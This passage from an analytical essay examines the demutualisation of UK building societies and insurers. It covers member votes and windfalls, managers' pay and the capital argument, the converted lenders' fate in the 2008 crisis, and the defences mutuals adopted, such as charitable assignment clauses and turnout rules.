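| Standard Life, June 2000 | Against | 45.7% | 54.3% | £6,000, according to campaigners |
| Nationwide, 2001 (board election) | Against | Under 470,000 votes for the leading rebel | 1.2 to 1.3 million for each sitting director | £500 or more |

Nationwide's members voted against conversion in 1998 by 1,135,587 to 1,101,887, a margin of 33,700, according to BBC figures quoted in a forum thread, *nationwide ballot*. The Irish Times' *Nationwide members back board and remain a mutual* reports that rebel members had forced the resolution on the board. Conversion needed the support of three quarters of the savers who voted, so a narrow win for the rebels would not have been enough, but it would have been hard to ignore.

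Three years later members could vote only on who sat on the board. The Independent's *Davis to leave Nationwide at year end* reports that 1.8 million of six million eligible members voted, and that Andrew Muir, the leading rebel, got about half as many votes as in 1998. The windfall had fallen from about £2,000 to an estimated £500 or more. For a borrower losing £180 a year, the losses would outweigh the windfall after about three years instead of 17, so support should have fallen. But this calculation gives a typical saver no reason to vote against either amount, and a great many savers must have done so.

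Nationwide's branch staff, many of whom feared for their jobs, pressed members hard before the 1997 vote, which may have affected the result. Members may also have acted out of public spirit, and The Independent praised them afterwards for putting the public good above narrow self-interest. The newspaper's *It's still too soon to write off the remaining mutual societies completely* mentions a theory that Hardern's publicity stunts increased the vote against him.

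In the table, the board's view seems to matter more than the size of the windfall. Woolwich's board backed conversion, and 95 per cent of the vote was in favour, for shares that the society valued at £850 or more. At Standard Life, a mutual life insurer whose board opposed conversion, 54.3 per cent of those who voted said no, even though Fred Woollard, a financier based in Monaco, had told members it would bring them £6,000 each on average (Insurance Journal, 2000). Six votes at four institutions can't prove much, and people may trust an insurer with their pension for different reasons than they trust a mortgage lender. Still, the board writes to every member to explain the choice, and someone campaigning against the board usually can't.

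### Bradford & Bingley

Bradford & Bingley was the first society whose members voted to convert against their board's wishes. Stephen Major, a plumber from Lisburn in Northern Ireland, proposed the motion in 1999 and told members they could expect about £2,000 each. The board spent £5 million campaigning against it. On 26 April the society announced that more than 62 per cent of 1.5 million postal votes were in favour, according to CNNfn's *U.K. thrift set for $4B IPO* (1999).

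That result had no legal force because savers had not reached the required three quarters and 60 per cent of the borrowers who voted had said no. The board, which had opposed conversion, nevertheless decided to convert. Cicutti (1999), in *If societies are to fight carpetbaggers they must focus on their USP*, defended the decision, arguing that ignoring a majority would have enraged members, including many who had opposed the motion. A barrister who had spoken against conversion thought the board could have put a formal motion to members and still recommended a no vote.

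The £2,000 was never realistic. On the day of the result, CNNfn put the value of the business at about £2.5 billion and its membership at three million, or roughly £830 per member. By the final vote in July 2000, the estimated payment was about £730, within a range of £647 to £815, based on a valuation Goldman Sachs had made at the end of 1999. Members received this payment as 250 shares each when trading began that December, and the shares were worth £610 at the market price at the end of the first day.

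The difference mattered to borrowers. Berwick found that a £50,000 mortgage had cost £186 a year less at Bradford & Bingley than at Northern Rock, and £267 less than at Alliance & Leicester. A £2,000 windfall would have offset a loss of that size for 10 to 16 years, and a £730 windfall for only three to four and a half.

On the sum alone, borrowers should have opposed the final vote even more firmly than the first. Yet a majority of the borrowers who voted must have supported it, because the law required one and the conversion went ahead. One likely reason is that the board had changed its advice. Another is that the society had already raised its mortgage rate. The year before, it and the Yorkshire had both charged 6.6 per cent. By July 2000 Bradford & Bingley charged 7.64 per cent and the Yorkshire 7.29, so borrowers were already paying for the conversion before they received any shares.

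### Selling a claim at AXA

A similar choice came up in life insurance, in a company that already had shareholders. A with-profits policy guarantees a minimum payout and adds bonuses if the insurer's investments do well. A surplus builds up because the insurer may hold back some of what the premiums earn in good years, which it uses to top up payouts in bad years (O'Brien, 2016, *It's Time Now to Tackle a Scandal*). The part of the fund beyond what the insurer realistically owes its policyholders is called the inherited estate. The money in such funds may go back generations, according to Out-Law News' *MPs call for shake-up of rules on with-profits surpluses*. When an insurer distributes the estate, policyholders usually get 90 per cent and shareholders 10 per cent.

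The French insurer AXA had an estate of about £1.7 billion in its British business, Equity & Law. In July 2000 it offered policyholders cash to give up their claim on future distributions. AXA would pay $450 million itself, about $600 (£400) per policyholder, and add $337 million in bonuses from the estate. The rest of the estate, about $2.1 billion, would stay with the company, which expected eventually to release $600 million to $750 million of it for itself (Insurance Journal, 2000).

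Later reports mix the cash and bonus figures. Insurance Journal (2000) reported in December that 660,000 policyholders would get £527 million, or 31 per cent of the estate, an average of £400 each. But £527 million divided among 660,000 people is about £800 each. The £400 appears to be the cash alone, and the 31 per cent appears to include the bonuses.

If AXA had distributed the whole estate on the usual terms, policyholders would have received about £2,300 each. Taking the £400 AXA offered was therefore the better choice for anyone who thought the chance of a full distribution was less than about one in six. Seventy-eight per cent of policyholders accepted the offer.

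About 1,400 objectors, with help from the Consumers' Association, argued in the High Court that AXA was paying too little, but the judge approved the scheme. According to the Law Gazette's *Financial Services*, he held that a policyholder had no reasonable expectation of receiving any of the estate while the policy lasted. Where the actuaries disagreed, he followed the independent actuary and the regulator. The association decided not to appeal, and Insurance Journal (2001) reported that it would instead keep pressing insurers to treat policyholders fairly. According to Professional Adviser's *Treasury calls for evidence in orphan assets inquiry*, the regulator later created the post of Policyholder Advocate in response to the case.

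The judge's reasoning was sound for any single policyholder, whose policy would probably end before a distribution. But the same would be true of later policyholders. Because each generation's claim was weak, AXA could buy out the present one cheaply and keep most of an estate that later ones might have shared.

### The case for the voters

Building society members had a stronger claim than this. The law had always entitled them to any surplus if their society closed, and the 1986 Act gave them a practical way to get it. The societies had also encouraged members to think of themselves as owners. In 1983 the societies' trade body, the BSA, wrote that customers, not shareholders, owned them. Members who had heard this for years, and then received a ballot paper with an offer of £1,500, had little reason to think the money belonged to anyone else.

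The boards had not always treated members like owners, either. Hardern complained that societies left members' savings in obsolete accounts that earned very little, while offering new customers better mortgages than existing ones. Members could not easily replace the board or sell their stake, so conversion was a rare chance to get something for it.

Patricia Hewitt, a Treasury minister, told the Commons that many of the proposals for protecting mutuals would make boards less accountable or limit the rights of members, "especially the less well off" (Hansard, *building societies*). A flat payment was worth most, relative to savings, to the members with the least. A member with £100 in the bank would have had little reason to forgo the payment for 0.25 per cent more interest.

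These are good reasons not to blame the voters, but weaker reasons to think that the members of a particular year should have received everything. Alliance & Leicester's flat scheme gave 250 shares to someone who had saved there for thirty years, the same 250 to someone who had joined shortly before the cut-off date, and none to someone who had closed an account a year earlier.

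## Managers, the need for capital and what conversion delivered

Until the Bradford & Bingley vote of 1999, boards had initiated every conversion. They sold the idea to members as a windfall, but their own arguments for it were mostly about capital and competition. Before Halifax floated, Mike Blackburn, one of its senior managers, described the arguments for conversion as "fairly arcane as far as our members are concerned" and expected only the payout to persuade them, as Cook and colleagues report. Managers also had a personal interest in the outcome.

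### What managers stood to gain

A share option is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. Its holder profits if the price rises and loses nothing if it falls. A mutual has no shares to offer, so its managers cannot have options. When Lloyds Bank agreed to buy the Cheltenham & Gloucester, the society's chief executive stood to receive options worth four times his basic salary, and eight other executives were also in line for them. The Financial Times put the chief executive's options at £1.4 million, according to *Building Societies' Demutualization and Managerial Private Interest* (Shiwakoti, 2005), though that was probably the value of the shares he could buy, not his profit. He and his family would also get £37,600 in cash, and the chairman and his family £55,000, presumably because, like other members, they had savings with the society.

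At Bradford & Bingley, one director's pay rose from £87,698 in 1999 to £221,530 in 2000, according to Bob Goodall, a campaigner against conversions. The society became a bank in December 2000, so the 2000 figure covers eleven months as a mutual. It may also include a one-off payment. At Abbey National, the annual cost of the directors roughly doubled, from £1.16 million in 1989, the year it converted, to £2.37 million in 1995.

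Shiwakoti compared chief executives at four societies that floated in 1997 (Alliance & Leicester, Halifax, Northern Rock and Woolwich) with those at 15 mutuals that had assets of more than £1 billion. The averages below are in 2000 prices and include options and other share awards.

| Year | Four converted societies | 15 mutuals |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £297,000 | £172,000 |
| 1996, the last full year before conversion | £479,000 | £216,000 |
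| 1997 | £718,000 | £237,000 |
| 2000 | £1,166,000 | £285,000 |

Pay rose by 293 per cent at the converters and 65 per cent at the mutuals. Even without the share awards, the converters' chief executives earned an average of £710,000 in 2000, well over twice what they had earned in 1993.

Higher pay might have been a reward for better results. Shiwakoti tested this using growth in assets, growth in profits and return on assets. Pay rose with all three at the mutuals but with none of them at the converters, which were growing no faster than the mutuals. However, the test covers only four converters, and it measures return on assets before deducting the interest paid to savers, so that measure mostly follows the general level of interest rates. The converters were also about seven times as large as the mutuals and had joined an industry with a reputation for higher pay. Shiwakoti concludes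 only that one cannot rule out self-interest as a motive, which seems fair. A rise in pay after conversion does not prove why a board proposed converting, and managers who gain from a decision may still have made the right one.

The five-year limit on large shareholdings also gave the managers of a converted society some job security, which mattered because mutuals were not entirely safe from bidders. An outsider could encourage members to demand a vote on conversion, replace the directors if they resisted, and then buy the new company. A bidder tried something like this at the Leek society in 1997 and failed, and another tried at the Chelsea in 2000. Cook and colleagues suggest that Northern Rock and Alliance & Leicester, both medium-sized, may have converted partly to avoid a contested takeover. The limit did not prevent every sale, as Barclays bought Woolwich in October 2000, little more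 than three years after Woolwich floated.

Mutual status does not guarantee modest pay either. The mortgage trade magazine MPA's *As Nationwide boss's pay nearly doubles* reports that in 2025 Nationwide's members objected to a 43 per cent increase in the maximum pay of its chief executive, Debbie Crosbie, calling it "an obscenity". By June 2026, her actual pay had nearly doubled in a year.

### The argument about capital

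Halifax, Alliance & Leicester, Northern Rock and Woolwich all gave easier access to capital as a reason for converting, as OpenAI later did for replacing its profit cap. A lender needs capital of its own to absorb losses, and the more it lends, the more it needs. Let c be a society's capital as a share of its assets, and p the profit it keeps each year as a share of its assets. Its capital then grows at a rate of p/c, which is also the fastest its assets can grow without the capital ratio falling:

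g = p/c

A society with capital equal to 5 per cent of its assets and annual retained profit equal to 0.5 per cent can grow by 10 per cent a year without lowering its capital ratio. To grow by 20 per cent, it has to raise capital elsewhere or have less capital to absorb losses on each loan. A company can sell new shares, but its shareholders expect dividends. If a company with the same capital and profit pays out half its profit, it can grow by only 5 per cent a year from retained profit.

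The 1997 law also required societies to hold at least 75 per cent of their business assets in home loans and to raise at least half their funds from individual members. Larger societies complained that they could not spread their risks beyond housing. The Bank of England's *The development of the building societies sector in the 1980s* describes how societies needed further deregulation to compete effectively with banks, which had fewer restrictions on funding. Supporters of conversion also argued that shareholders would discipline managers, whom members almost never removed.

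The claim that mutuals needed capital has some support. Bright Law's *Demutualisation of building societies and financial mutuals in UK* reports that in 2004 a parliamentary group that supported mutuals concluded that the search for new capital, not regulation, was the main cause of conversions. The AFM's *All Party Inquiry into Mutual Capital* records that ten years later another parliamentary inquiry was still recommending new kinds of capital for mutuals.

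But societies had alternatives to conversion. They could borrow long-term, sell bundles of their mortgages to investors, or issue permanent interest-bearing shares, which pay interest but never have to be repaid. Nationwide was one of several that issued them. Managers also faced pressure from people other than shareholders, because savers could leave at short notice and regulators encouraged strong societies to absorb weak ones. Between April 1981 and April 1993, 115 of 200 societies disappeared through mergers, and those that had reported a loss were much more likely to be absorbed.

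### Did the converters need the money?

The newspaper column *Once there were building societies* (Warner, 2008) describes two common justifications for conversion that could hardly both have applied to the same society at once. Mutuals were said to have too much capital, which they ought to hand out, and too little access to capital, which held back their growth.

In 1999 Thomson Financial BankWatch found that societies that converted had stronger capital before converting than those that stayed mutual. It also found that all the converters were trying to reduce their capital ratios, and it found little sign that they were using their new access to share markets. Cook and colleagues treat this as strong evidence against the capital argument, though they took it from a summary in the BSA's own newsletter.

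A later study, *Organizational Form, Business Strategies and the Demise of Demutualized Building Societies*, contradicts half of it. Shiwakoti, Iqbal and Funnell used data from 1987 to 2007 to compare all ten societies that left the sector with ten large mutuals and seven banks. They matched each converter with a mutual and a bank that had earned a similar return on assets before the conversion. In the three years before conversion, the median converter had capital of 4.89 per cent of assets, against 5.49 per cent at the mutuals. The two studies may have used different measures of capital. Shiwakoti and colleagues counted only equity and reserves, while regulators' ratios also include some debt and give less weight to safe loans.

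If the later figures are right, the converters had slightly more reason to want capital than BankWatch thought, but they still do not seem to have been short of it. Before conversion, retained profits added 12.4 per cent a year to the median converter's capital while its assets grew by 9.1 per cent, so g in the formula was higher than the society needed. In the five years after conversion, retained profits added only 8.4 per cent a year, assets grew by 12.9 per cent and the capital ratio fell to 4.45 per cent. These are medians and do not describe any one lender exactly, but one would expect this pattern from companies that now had to pay dividends.

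The mutuals grew by 13.2 per cent a year, slightly faster than the converters, while keeping their capital at about 5.2 per cent and selling no ordinary shares. Some of their growth probably came from customers who had left the converted societies. Halifax spent £153 million on its conversion, or 27 per cent of its profit after tax.

A lender may have good reasons to cut its capital, because idle capital is expensive. But this supports the view that societies had too much capital, when they had told members and the public that they needed more.

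### American life insurers

American managers made a similar case. The Society of Actuaries' *Demutualization* records a 1985 meeting at which speakers said that a converted insurer could raise more capital, buy other companies with its own shares and pay less income tax. Some also expected healthy pressure from shareholders.

Carson, Forster and McNamara (1998), in *Changes in Ownership Structure*, compared life insurers that converted with those that remained mutuals. The converters had larger surpluses relative to their assets. Insurers with a lot of free cash flow, meaning money beyond what they could profitably invest, were also more likely to convert. The paper acknowledges that some insurers probably did need capital, but a shortage of capital does not explain why the richer ones converted. The paper suggests that conversion may instead have been a way to take value from policyholders,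 or a way to stop managers from wasting spare cash. The evidence fits both explanations, because a large surplus attracts outsiders and gives careless managers more to spend.

Other researchers found more support for the capital argument. Viswanathan and Cummins (2003) concluded in *Ownership Structure Changes in the Insurance Industry* that access to capital was the main motive for converting, for both life and health insurers and property and liability insurers. Wang and colleagues report in *Demutualization and Demand for Reinsurance* that the property and liability mutuals that converted in that study tended to have lower surpluses. The capital argument is therefore fairly convincing for property insurers, but the evidence is divided for life insurers, which resemble building societies more closely because they hold customers' money for decades.

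Conversion may still have made life insurers more efficient. *The Demise of the Mutual Organizational Form* (Erhemjamts and Leverty, 2010) found that insurers owned by shareholders were more efficient than mutuals between 1995 and 2004. But *Efficiency and Demutualization* (Jeng, Lai and McNamara, 2007), which studied conversions in the 1980s and 1990s, found on one of its two measures that the improvement came before conversion. Managers who are about to sell shares have a reason to cut costs first, so some of the improvement may have come from preparing for the sale.

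### Rates, costs and branches

The table gives medians from Shiwakoti and colleagues for the three years before conversion and the five years after it. The interest margin is the interest a lender receives minus the interest it pays, as a share of its interest-earning assets.

| Measure | Converters before | Converters after | Mutuals before | Mutuals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest margin | 3.28% | 1.81% | 3.04% | 1.28% |
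| Operating costs as a share of assets | 1.35% | 1.28% | 1.36% | 0.93% |
| Operating costs as a share of income | 56.6% | 52.6% | 57.1% | 58.7% |
| Pre-tax return on equity | 22.4% | 25.0% | 16.1% | 13.2% |
| Share of funding from retail savers | 74.8% | 66.8% | 78.9% | 75.4% |
| Loans for every £100 of deposits | £114 | £125 | £108 | £111 |
| Yearly provision for bad loans | 0.17% | 0.14% | 0.26% | 0.06% |

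Margins fell everywhere in the 1990s, so customers of a converted society did not necessarily see them widen. But the gap between converters and mutuals grew from 0.24 to 0.53 percentage points. The extra 0.29 points come to £145 a year on a £50,000 loan, a little less than the £170 to £200 that borrowers lost according to newspaper comparisons in 1997. In practice, savers and borrowers shared the cost. Shiwakoti and colleagues also cite Heffernan's *The effect of UK building society conversion on pricing behaviour* (2005), which found that converted societies had the highest margins on most products between 1995 and 2001.

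The mutuals' costs per pound of assets fell by about a third, while the converters' hardly fell. The converters look more efficient on the ratio of costs to income, the measure banks usually report. The mutuals' ratio did not improve because their income per pound of assets fell at least as fast as their costs. Judging by these medians, the converters' income per pound of assets stayed about the same, and their return on equity suggests that shareholders did well out of this.

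*Should we preach to the non-converted?* (Bien, 2000) reports that in July 2000 the converted lenders Halifax, Woolwich and Northern Rock charged borrowers between 7.74 and 7.79 per cent, compared with 7.49 per cent at the Portman and Skipton societies and 7.29 per cent at Nationwide. It also found that small savers could do better at a converted society. Woolwich paid 5 per cent on balances from £50, while the Portman's instant-access account paid 0.5 per cent on anything under £500. Lewis estimated that a Bradford & Bingley borrower with a £50,000 mortgage would pay £4,640 less over 20 years than a Halifax borrower. A windfall invested in a rising stock market might have earned more than that.

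Analysts were not very impressed with the new banks. In one year in the late 1990s, pre-tax profits at four of them rose by between 7 and 20 per cent, while those at Nationwide, which had stayed mutual, rose by 41 per cent, according to The CFO, a magazine for finance directors. John Leonard of Salomon Smith Barney doubted that Halifax was doing anything differently, "apart from publishing more copies of its annual report". But a single year's profits are weak evidence of performance, especially at a mutual, which can choose to give its members better rates instead of making more profit.

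The converters also closed branches. Abbey National shut several hundred small ones between 1989 and 1996 and planned to close 200 more after it bought the National & Provincial. A year after Halifax took over Birmingham Midshires, it announced the closure of 47 branches, a third of the total. Societies that stayed mutual lost just over 1 per cent of their branches in the year covered by a 1999 KPMG survey, a much smaller share than the banks lost. Some of the closures would have happened without conversion, because merged lenders often have two branches in the same street. Organisations with an interest in the answer also funded much of the research. The BSA paid for a Newcastle University study of branches and helped to fund the work of Cook and colleagues.

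### What became of the ten societies

By the end of 2008, none of the ten was still an independent company. The dates come from the BSA.

| Society | What had happened by the end of 2008 |
|---|---|
| Abbey National | Santander, a Spanish bank, bought it in November 2004 |
| Cheltenham & Gloucester | Part of Lloyds since 1995 |
| National & Provincial | Part of Abbey National since 1996 |
| Alliance & Leicester | Santander bought it in October 2008 |
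| Halifax | Merged with Bank of Scotland in 2001 to form HBOS, which Lloyds agreed to take over in September 2008 |
| Woolwich | Barclays bought it in October 2000 |
| Bristol & West | Part of Bank of Ireland since 1997; its branches and savings business went to Britannia, a mutual, in 2005 |
| Northern Rock | The government took it into public ownership in February 2008 |
| Birmingham Midshires | Part of Halifax since 1999, and later of HBOS |
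| Bradford & Bingley | The government took over its mortgages in September 2008, and Santander took its savings accounts |

Woolwich, Halifax and Abbey National gave up their independence between 2000 and 2004, well before the financial crisis. This was a consequence of conversion, since nobody can buy a controlling stake in a building society. It did not necessarily do harm, because customers can be well served after a takeover. Warner blamed Abbey National's sale on its management's hubris.

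### Conversion and the financial crisis

The wider margins, branch closures and higher pay all came before 2007, so the financial crisis cannot have caused them. The crisis did bring down Northern Rock, Bradford & Bingley and HBOS, but conversion had allowed them to take risks that the law did not let mutuals take.

Northern Rock relied heavily on wholesale funding, which is money borrowed from banks and investors instead of savers. Such loans have to be renewed often, while mortgages last for decades. When the markets stopped lending in 2007, Northern Rock could not replace the money, and its savers rushed to withdraw their deposits. In 2006 it had lent £321 for every £100 of deposits. A building society had to raise at least half its funds from individual members, which would have kept the figure to roughly £200, so Northern Rock could not have grown in this way as a mutual. The Oxford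 Centre for Mutual and Employee-owned Business' *Converting failed financial institutions into mutual organisations* (2009), a report for the BSA, gives reliance on wholesale funding as the main reason the converted societies did worse than the others.

Shiwakoti and colleagues found the same shift, in milder form, across the group. Within five years of conversion, the median converter's share of funding from savers fell by eight percentage points, while the mutuals' fell by three. The median converter's provisions for bad loans, lower than the mutuals' before conversion, were more than twice as high afterwards. Just before the crisis, the converters averaged £400 of loans for every £100 of deposits, compared with £126 at the mutuals and £115 at the big banks. Northern Rock raised that average a good deal, and its own figure passed £850 in the year of the run, partly because savers were withdrawing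 their deposits.

Options may have encouraged this, since they reward managers for gains and do not punish them for losses. Shiwakoti and colleagues did not test that.

Few people saw the danger at the time. In 2006 a parliamentary inquiry into the cost of conversions heard that Northern Rock had performed strongly since 1997. MPA quotes the bank's spokesperson: "It is clear that mutual status does not encourage efficiency." The government nationalized the bank less than two years after the inquiry reported.

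The crisis would have hurt these lenders in any case. Royal Bank of Scotland, which had never been a mutual, also needed a government rescue. Researchers at Cass, a London business school, found that returns fell at both banks and building societies in 2008 and 2009, although the societies fared much better. The Dunfermline, a mutual, failed in 2009, and some other societies had lent too much on commercial property. The ten converters were also much larger on average than the mutuals in the comparison, and their boards may have been more ambitious to begin with. Halifax or Northern Rock might have found other ways to take risks if they had stayed mutual.

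Access to share markets did help in the crisis. By June 2008 HBOS and Bradford & Bingley were asking shareholders for new capital, which a mutual could not have done. But they needed the money to cover losses, not to grow, and HBOS shares were by then worth less than half their flotation price. Halifax members who had kept their free shares had lost much of the windfall.

Mutual ownership on its own does not seem to make a lender cautious. In *'The Paradox of Success'*, Samy (2011) found that large building societies took more risks between the world wars than before 1914, and linked this to growth, competition and managers' self-interest. The legal limit on wholesale funding probably protected the remaining societies in 2007 at least as much as their members' votes did. A 2007 Act, passed just as the crisis started, allowed the Treasury to raise that limit to as much as 75 per cent of a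 society's funds, but ten years later the Treasury had still not used the power.

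## How the remaining mutuals defended themselves

By the end of October 1997, eight of the ten societies that would leave the sector had done so. Boards that wanted to stay mutual could not repeal their members' right to convert, so they tried to remove the reasons for using it. Nationwide, the largest remaining society, faced the greatest threat. Its members had rejected rebel candidates for the board that July, but people kept opening accounts in the hope of a later vote on conversion.

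### Signing the windfall away

Since 3 November 1997, new members of Nationwide have had to accept the terms of its *Charitable assignment*. If the society ever agrees to transfer its whole business to a company, any conversion benefits due to these members go to the Nationwide Foundation, a charity set up in 1997, or to another charity that the foundation names. Conversion benefits are whatever a member would receive under the terms of the transfer, such as cash or free shares, but not the member's own savings.

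The agreement binds people while they are members and for two years afterwards. The two extra years are presumably there because membership ends on the day a society converts, and the new bank might later give shares to savers who stay.

Each new member makes the charitable assignment agreement with both the society, in return for the account, and the foundation, in return for membership of the charity. According to the Nationwide Foundation's *Charitable Assignment*, each is meant to be able to enforce the agreement alone. A future board that favoured conversion therefore could not cancel the assignments by itself.

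The society and the foundation together could change the terms, although both promise not to release anyone. The foundation's trustees would find it hard to justify giving up a claim that might be worth billions of pounds, but they are not wholly independent of the society, which provides most of the foundation's income. The board can also stop asking new customers to sign if it decides that this is in the society's interests and announces it in a press release, though those who have signed would remain bound.

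Members who sign away the windfall payment keep an equal vote. The payment, W in the break-even formula for conversion, is now zero for them, so they lose from conversion if interest rates worsen at all. A carpetbagger with £100 in an account has no payout to wait for. Genuine customers give up almost nothing by signing, because the windfall is remote and the account is useful straight away. The proposal that AI firms sign a windfall clause early similarly relies on their signing while the windfall is remote.

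The assignment does not affect managers' reasons for wanting to convert, such as share options. A board may also be able to weaken the assignment through the way it divides the payout. The charity receives only what the member would otherwise have received, so it would get little from a scheme that paid long-standing members generously and newer ones little. The foundation would probably contest such a scheme.

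Other societies adopted similar schemes, described in Cumberland Building Society's *Windfall rights*, Nottingham Building Society's *Charitable assignment* and Newbury Building Society's *Charitable Assignment*.

| Society | Start of scheme | Who gets the money | New members covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide | November 1997 | Nationwide Foundation | Savers and borrowers |
| Cumberland Building Society | November 1998 | A charitable foundation | Savers |
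| Nottingham Building Society | January 1999 | Charities Aid Foundation | Savers without a mortgage |
| Newbury Building Society | February 2000 | Charities Aid Foundation | Savers |

Leaving borrowers out may do little harm, since many of them would lose more from higher mortgage rates than they would gain from a windfall.

### How the electorate changes

The assignment gave almost no protection at first, because existing members did not have to sign. They could choose to, according to the Nationwide Foundation's *Our relationship with Nationwide*, but had no financial reason to. Protection grows as voting members who have signed gradually replace those who have not.

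Suppose a society has a million members, and each year 8 per cent leave and the same number join. The share of members who have not signed after n years is 0.92^n, or about 43 per cent after ten years. The table assumes that older members all vote for conversion and newer ones never do.

| Years after the scheme starts | Older members who can still collect | Effect on a conversion or takeover |
|---|---|---|
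| 4 | 72% | Older members lose if everyone votes, as they need three quarters |
| 9 | 47% | They cannot supply yes votes from half of all savers, the usual test for a takeover |
| 10 | 43% | They can win a conversion only if few newer members vote |
| 12 | 37% | They cannot supply the 37.5% of savers that a conversion needs at minimum |
| 29 | 9% | They are a small minority |

In the tenth year, the 434,000 older members could still win, but only narrowly. A conversion needs half of all savers to vote and three quarters of the votes to be in favour. Newer members could therefore defeat the plan if fewer than 66,000 of them voted or if more than about 145,000 voted no.

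Members hoping for a windfall can keep £100 in an account for decades at almost no cost, so the keenest supporters of conversion may be the last to leave. But growth in membership reduces their share of the total. Nationwide had about six million eligible members in 2001, and Norman (2026), in *Nationwide rebel claims mutual offered help for board seat at rival*, puts the number now at about 16 million. Even if all six million had joined before November 1997 and were still members, they would make up only about 37 per cent of today's membership.

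If newer members simply gave up their shares instead of assigning them to a charity, older members would have more reason to convert every year. Suppose the society in the example would pay out £1 billion, or £1,000 a member. After ten years, the 434,000 older members would split the whole amount and get £2,300 each. With an assignment, they still get £1,000 each and the charity gets £566 million.

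### Closing the door

Before Nationwide required new members to assign any windfall to charity, it tried limiting new accounts. Verity (1997), in *Carpetbaggers must give windfalls to charity*, reported that it stopped opening them in June 1997, when 25,000 people a day were applying. It then required high minimum balances from new savers, which also put off children and other people who simply wanted to save. Nationwide expected to drop the high minimums once new members had to sign the assignment.

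A board can close or reopen membership whenever it likes. Closing it doesn't affect carpetbaggers who have already joined, and a society can't stay closed for long because it needs new savers to replace those who leave. Staying closed would also make conversion more tempting, since fewer and fewer members would share the same reserves.

According to Cook and colleagues, some boards went further and suspended the membership of suspected carpetbaggers or declared conversion proposals invalid under the society's rules. These measures affect only the people or motions a board singles out, and a later board could drop them.

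### Rules for calling a vote

The *Building Societies Act 1997* changed the rules on members' meetings under the heading "Accountability to members", and some of the changes helped campaigners. A hundred members could now require a special meeting and have a statement of up to 500 words sent to everyone entitled to attend. If the board did not call the meeting within 28 days, the members could call it themselves and reclaim their expenses from the society, which could recover the money from the directors responsible.

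The Act also let societies protect themselves from repeated campaigns. Their rules could require up to two years' membership and a deposit of up to £25 from each person who signed. They could also allow the board to refuse a meeting about a proposal similar to one members had defeated in the previous two or three years. This last rule would protect a society for a while after a failed vote, but would not have helped Bradford & Bingley, whose members voted yes the first time.

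Late in 1999, after that vote, the regulator made campaigning harder. *The Building Societies (Members' Requisitions) Order 1999* (1999) raised the number of members needed to call a special meeting from 100 to 500. Related orders raised the number needed to put a resolution to the annual meeting to 500 at all but the smallest societies, and the number a society could require for a board nomination to between 50 and 250. These thresholds stop a few friends from forcing a vote, but an organized campaign can still meet them in a society with millions of members.

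The 50 per cent turnout rule for conversions is a much higher barrier, and it applies to boards as well as rebels. It appears in *Establishment, Incorporation and Constitution of Building Societies*, a schedule to the 1986 Act, and members cannot vote to remove it. But the Treasury introduced the rule by order and could presumably lower it by another order, without a new Act. The Treasury also inherited the regulator's power to change the number of signatures, so both defences depend partly on the government of the day.

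Two other rules affect managers' motives for converting. Under the 1997 Act, members must vote separately on any extra pay or share options that directors would receive because of a transfer. The vote covers only the terms of the transfer, so the new company can still raise pay later. The converted company also has five years' protection from takeover, but according to the Building Societies Association's *The Building Societies Act 1986* (2009), this ends if the company takes over another regulated financial firm, if holders of three quarters of its shares vote to waive it, or if the regulator so directs. A board that converts to buy other lenders therefore exposes its own company to a takeover bid.

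### Paying members to stay

Societies also tried to make staying mutual worth more. On the day Nationwide announced its charity clause, its instant-access account paid 6.7 per cent, compared with 6.5 per cent at its closest rivals, Tesco and Sainsbury's. Cook and colleagues cite a 1999 KPMG survey in which the average society's interest margin was 1.55 per cent, half a percentage point below that of the large commercial lenders.

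When a mutual offers better rates, its members lose more each year by converting, but the difference is much larger for borrowers than for savers. Half a percentage point is worth £150 a year on a £30,000 mortgage, more than the £100 that a £2,000 windfall would earn at 5 per cent interest. On £5,000 of savings it is worth only £25 a year, so better rates rarely persuade savers to oppose conversion unless the windfall is small.

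In June 2023 Nationwide paid £344 million, about 15 per cent of its annual profit, directly to around 3.4 million customers, according to City AM's *Takeover bids, millionaire CEOs and angry members* (2024). That is about £100 each. A yearly payment of that size would be worth as much as a £2,000 windfall earning 5 per cent interest. But only about a fifth of members qualified, and a board can stop such payments at any time.

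Generosity to current members also leaves smaller reserves for later ones. In the KPMG survey, societies' average capital ratio had fallen from 8.4 to 8.29 per cent as they cut their margins. A 1997 study by the investment bank SBC Warburg Dillon Read found that four of the largest societies could sustain their pricing indefinitely, and the others for nine to 34 years.

### The LV= vote

In December 2021 members of the insurer LV=, formerly Liverpool Victoria, voted on whether to sell the business to Bain Capital, an American private equity firm, for £530 million. The board recommended the sale. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, had not objected to a vote, and members would receive £100 each, £111 million in all, according to its letter to an MP, *Update regarding the future of Liverpool Victoria* (2021).

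Wallace (2021), in *LV= reveals result of takeover bid*, reports that 174,240 of LV='s 1.16 million members voted on the sale, a turnout of 15 per cent. The vote was 119,225 to 52,561 in favour, or 69 per cent, short of the 75 per cent required. The sale would have passed if about 9,600 opponents had voted for it.

Only 5 per cent of members voted no, and only 10 per cent voted yes. The three-quarters rule let a small group of opponents stop a sale that the board wanted. The size of the payment may have mattered too, since £100 was far less than building society members had received in the 1990s.

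LV='s rules also required a turnout of 50 per cent for a transfer to a company that was not a mutual, and this vote fell far short of that. Knowing this could be a problem, the board asked members on the same day to remove the rule. That second vote needed three quarters of those taking part, with no minimum turnout, followed by court approval. A small minority of members could thus have removed a rule meant to ensure that half of them took part. Building society members can't do this, because their turnout rule is in an Act of Parliament rather than the society's own constitution.

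After the vote, LV= said it would consider whether it could stay mutual, alone or through a merger. S&P Global (2021) reported that Royal London, a larger mutual insurer, had proposed a merger that would let LV= members become members of Royal London.

### Low turnout and the power of boards

Most members of building societies do not vote. About 618,000 members, or about 4 per cent of those eligible to vote, took part in Nationwide's annual meeting in July 2026, according to Nationwide's *AGM results* (2026). In 2001, when rebels were still campaigning for a windfall, 30 per cent voted. Turnout at the Coventry was 4.93 per cent in 2026, according to Coventry Building Society's *AGM results* (2026).

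Turnout this low makes conversion very difficult, because half of all savers must vote. But turnout can reach that level. Almost two thirds of Abbey National's savers voted in 1989, when they were offered free shares, and Bradford & Bingley met the 50 per cent test in 2000. Members who have assigned their windfalls have less reason to vote, so the assignment and the turnout rule reinforce each other.

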